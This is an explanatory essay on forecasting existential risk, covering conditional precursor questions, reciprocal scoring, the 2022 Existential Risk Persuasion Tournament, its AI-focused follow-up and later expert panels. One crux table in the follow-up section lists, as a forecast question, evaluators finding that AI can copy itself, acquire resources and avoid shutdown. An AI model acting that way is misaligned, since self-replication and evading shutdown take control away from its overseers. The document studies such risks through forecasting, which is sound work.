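Karger and colleagues propose working back from a catastrophe to earlier events that people can check within a few years. A good precursor must be both informative about the long-term risk and reasonably likely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of extinction, but it is so unlikely that asking about it teaches us almost nothing. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely but would barely change the long-term risk.

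The weakness of forecasting precursors is that their link to the catastrophe may be unknown. Someone can forecast skirmishes very well and have no idea how often they lead to nuclear war. With conditional questions, forecasters have to state that link by giving one probability of the catastrophe if the precursor happens and another if it doesn't.

In one made-up example, there is a 50% chance that AI passes a demanding software engineering test by 2030. The chance of economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI passes and 10% if it doesn't. The risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 is 20% if AI passes the test and growth is that fast, 8% if only the first happens, 5% if only the second happens and 1% if neither does. The risk is therefore 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8% = 13.4% if AI passes the test and 1.4% if it fails, or 7.4% overall. Once the test result is known, a forecaster who accepts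 these numbers would move from 7.4% to either 13.4% or 1.4%.

Karger and colleagues choose among questions by dividing the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches (here 12 percentage points) by the typical disagreement among forecasters within each branch. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series scores about zero. But the ratio measures only what forecasters believe, so if they all share a mistaken theory of how AI becomes dangerous, they will agree closely within each branch and the question will score highly.

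Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about causes. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of mask mandates. Suppose a pandemic will kill either 300,000 or 100,000 people, a mandate cuts deaths by a fifth, and the government will impose one only in the severe case. Forecasters should then expect 240,000 deaths with a mandate and 100,000 without, even though the mandate saves lives. They can avoid this problem by estimating what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately and nothing else changed, but, as with Reagan's military build-up, the question can't be resolved.

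Even good precursors help only if there is time to act on them. Karger and colleagues think policymakers can often rely on a series of forecasts, each looking 5 to 10 years ahead, and change course as new information arrives. That seems reasonable for a slowly worsening arms race, but much less so for a catastrophe that comes without warning.

### Reciprocal scoring

For questions that won't resolve in time, or ever, Tetlock and his collaborators suggest scoring forecasters against each other's forecasts. They divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person according to how closely she predicts the other team's median forecast. The results are available within days.

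It isn't obvious why rewarding matching answers should produce honest forecasts. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, 500 million is the only stable answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, the choice people settle on when they can't communicate but expect others to reason as they do.

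Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They randomly assigned participants to a prize for accuracy, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, respectively. Reciprocal scoring therefore worked about as well as ordinary scoring, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that covered the whole range of each forecast. This is good evidence that the method makes people try. It is much weaker evidence that the method works for questions a century away, because on short-range questions people share plenty of information that can lead them all to the right answer.

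In August 2020 the researchers asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to estimate how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies' effects in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts of total deaths, however, were much too low. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 deaths that year by late September.

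The teams' agreement gave no warning of this because a shared error cancels out when their forecasts are compared. Suppose the truth is T, both teams share an error s, and each has an error of its own, e₁ or e₂. Their forecasts are T + s + e₁ and T + s + e₂, so the gap between them is e₁ − e₂. Neither team loses any money for the shared error, however large it is.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from reporting unusual views. In the researchers' model, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from others. If she believes the risk is 10%, expects the other team to say 1% and gives the prize nine-tenths of the weight, she will report 1.9%. To counter this, the researchers propose using forecasters with strong records, who have reason to expect unbiased answers from each other. In the COVID-19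 exercise, 7 of the 19 people who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the average difference was only about 15%. The 2022 tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring for their long-range questions, on which specialists and superforecasters held very different views.

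## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and its dispute over AI

In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for a grant to run a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The best-known estimates at the time came from a widely cited table in *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his own probabilities for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock had looked for a systematic survey of a large group about these risks and couldn't find one.

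### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half domain experts. The organisers used a recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, to ask for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for three or four months. They offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Tetlock said in the notice that he wanted to explore "how much predictive value we can extract from human judgment" in areas that some thoughtful sceptics considered impossible to forecast.

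Two analysts decided who counted as an expert by looking at publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists at think tanks.

The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Every participant forecast these outcomes for several dates up to 2100 and answered a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions.

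Participants first made their forecasts privately. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. Participants could also earn bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts, a form of reciprocal scoring.

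### The forecasts

The table gives each group's median probabilities by 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
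| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | about 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The experts' probability of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters', although the difference is less than three percentage points. The ratio matters more when weighing risks against benefits, because the expected losses differ by the same factor. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe to study whether faster science is worth the added danger, and his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he chose.

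The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity than about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median forecast for catastrophe gives a crude estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

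Experts and superforecasters differed less about what AI would be able to do. The median expert expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters expected this by 2050. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. Superforecasters seem to have thought that society would adopt very capable machines slowly and regulate them along the way.

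Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other during four months of debate. Experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger doesn't put much weight even on this movement, because participants influenced each other and were reading the same news about AI.

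### Explanations of the gap

The tournament may have drawn experts who were unusually worried about AI. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Many AI safety specialists also chose the field because they already feared AI. Dropout may have narrowed the group further. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts left the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

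Karger replies that selection could also have worked the other way. The most alarmed experts may have preferred to spend those 50 hours reducing the danger. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. He also notes that the experts' figures resemble those in earlier expert surveys, but those surveys could have had the same bias.

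The near-identical forecasts for asteroids and other natural causes are better evidence. They show that experts don't exaggerate every small probability, and that the two groups can agree when they have a geological record to start from. They don't rule out selection on AI, since people could go into AI work because they fear AI and still hold ordinary views about asteroids. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that part of the dispute is about how fragile the world is and has little to do with AI.

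Other critics thought the superforecasters knew too little about AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before" and couldn't absorb them in a few months alongside a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, similarly complained that he hadn't noticed anyone among the experts with substantial expertise in machine learning.

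Some evidence links knowledge to worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because reading the arguments persuades people, or because people who find the arguments silly stop reading them.

The tournament may also have given participants too little reason to engage with each other. They argued in comment threads with teammates who were mostly identified only by anonymous usernames. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Some exchanges made no progress, such as one Karger remembers in which an expert cited Ord's book and a superforecaster answered that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

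A separate survey raises doubts about the size of all these estimates. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public the same questions and got medians of 2% for extinction from AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. They then showed the same people the true probabilities of some rare events, similar to being killed by lightning. The median for extinction from any cause fell to one in 15 million. The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million, although respondents had been given no new arguments about AI.

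Some of the public may only have meant "very unlikely". When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the new lowest number. As of Karger's 2024 interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts, who are probably more used to small probabilities. Still, both groups' figures may depend partly on how the organisers asked the question. This could explain the gap between them only if one group is more easily swayed than the other.

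### A second attempt at agreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up that covered only AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts whose XPT forecasts of extinction from AI had been below 1%. The worried group were AI safety and generalist researchers, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or by others in effective altruism.

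The format addressed most of the complaints about the XPT. The sceptics read introductory material on AI risk and questioned specialists, including some from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call, usually with a moderator, with someone from the other side, and each summarised the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

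The two groups forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Outside events contributed to this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

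By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence that ignorance of the arguments wasn't the main cause of the dispute. It is good evidence about these 22 people, but the researchers had picked them because they disagreed strongly, and people with firm views at either extreme are probably the hardest to move. A superforecaster who had given 1% or 2% might have learned more from the same eight weeks.

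Both sides took an outside view, but they used different base rates and so started from very different probabilities. Sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and added that killing every human would take many steps, any of which could fail. The worried group pointed out that when humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the continents, the large mammals on most of them died out. The worried participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

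Events could still settle the dispute early if the sides expected different things to happen by 2030. The researchers therefore collected about 250 ideas for "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk, and gathered forecasts on the most promising. The table shows group medians for five of them.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried | Chance: sceptics | Long-term risk if it happens: worried | Long-term risk if it happens: sceptics |
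|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
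| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The first question was among the best for narrowing the disagreement. If evaluators find these abilities, the sceptics' estimate rises tenfold, and if they don't, the worried group's estimate falls a little. But for the median pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

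Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If her estimate is 0.1% now, she can see at most a 10% chance of it rising to 1% or more, because a larger chance would put the average above 0.1%. Anyone with a very low estimate must therefore expect most news to leave it very low.

For each group, the most informative question about the period before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if superforecasters did, but wouldn't change their view at all if the AI safety researchers became less worried. This may be reasonable, because a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. It also means that much of the evidence each side is waiting for is a change of mind among its own members.

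AI has since solved several famous open problems in mathematics, the subject of the table's last row, years before the 2030 deadline. By their own figures, the sceptics should hardly change their estimates in response, and the worried group should become very slightly less worried.

The two sides' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The worried group gave such outcomes a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Both sides also thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median date was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

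Rosenberg and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that much of the dispute is about timing. If the sceptics' 30% over a thousand years came from a constant annual risk, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times their figure for existential catastrophe in that period. The sceptics must therefore expect most of the danger to come later, most of the harm to stop well short of extinction, or both.

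### Scoring the short-term questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend.

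Both experts and superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. Experts had given an 8.6% chance of it happening that early, and superforecasters 2.3%. Language models also scored higher than either group expected on three tests covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. On average, experts had given these four outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

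This is a clear win for the experts, but its size depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they were far from independent, because the same general improvement in language models led to all of them. If we treat them as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only 2 to 1 or perhaps 4 to 1.

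The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only about AI, so it is hard to conclude that they are generally good at predicting technical change.

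The researchers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to believe, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. This result doesn't support the superforecasters' low figures or the experts' higher ones. In 2024, Karger had expected something like this, because the participants most and least worried about AI had given similar short-term forecasts. If two people give the same forecast for a test score in 2024 but disagree about whether governments will control AI, the score can't show whose long-term forecast to believe.

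The errors about AI weaken one argument for a low estimate, that dangerous systems will arrive too late to matter this century. But an earlier arrival date alone closes little of the gap between the superforecasters' and experts' estimates. Suppose a superforecaster had spread her 0.38% evenly over the 40 years between advanced AI in 2060 and the end of the century. If she now expects it in 2030 and keeps the same annual risk, her estimate rises to about 0.67% over 70 years. To reach the experts' 3%, she would also have to raise her estimate of the annual risk.

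The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### Newer forecasts of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys people about AI repeatedly to track how opinions change. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* found a mistake in how it had presented a question that involved predicting other people's answers, and the institute revised its report. Such questions are easy to misread because people's own forecasts can be quite different from what they expect others to say.

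*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) presents the panel's first results. Experts expected AI to have large effects by 2040, but the great majority of their forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were saying about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

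The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 6% a year.
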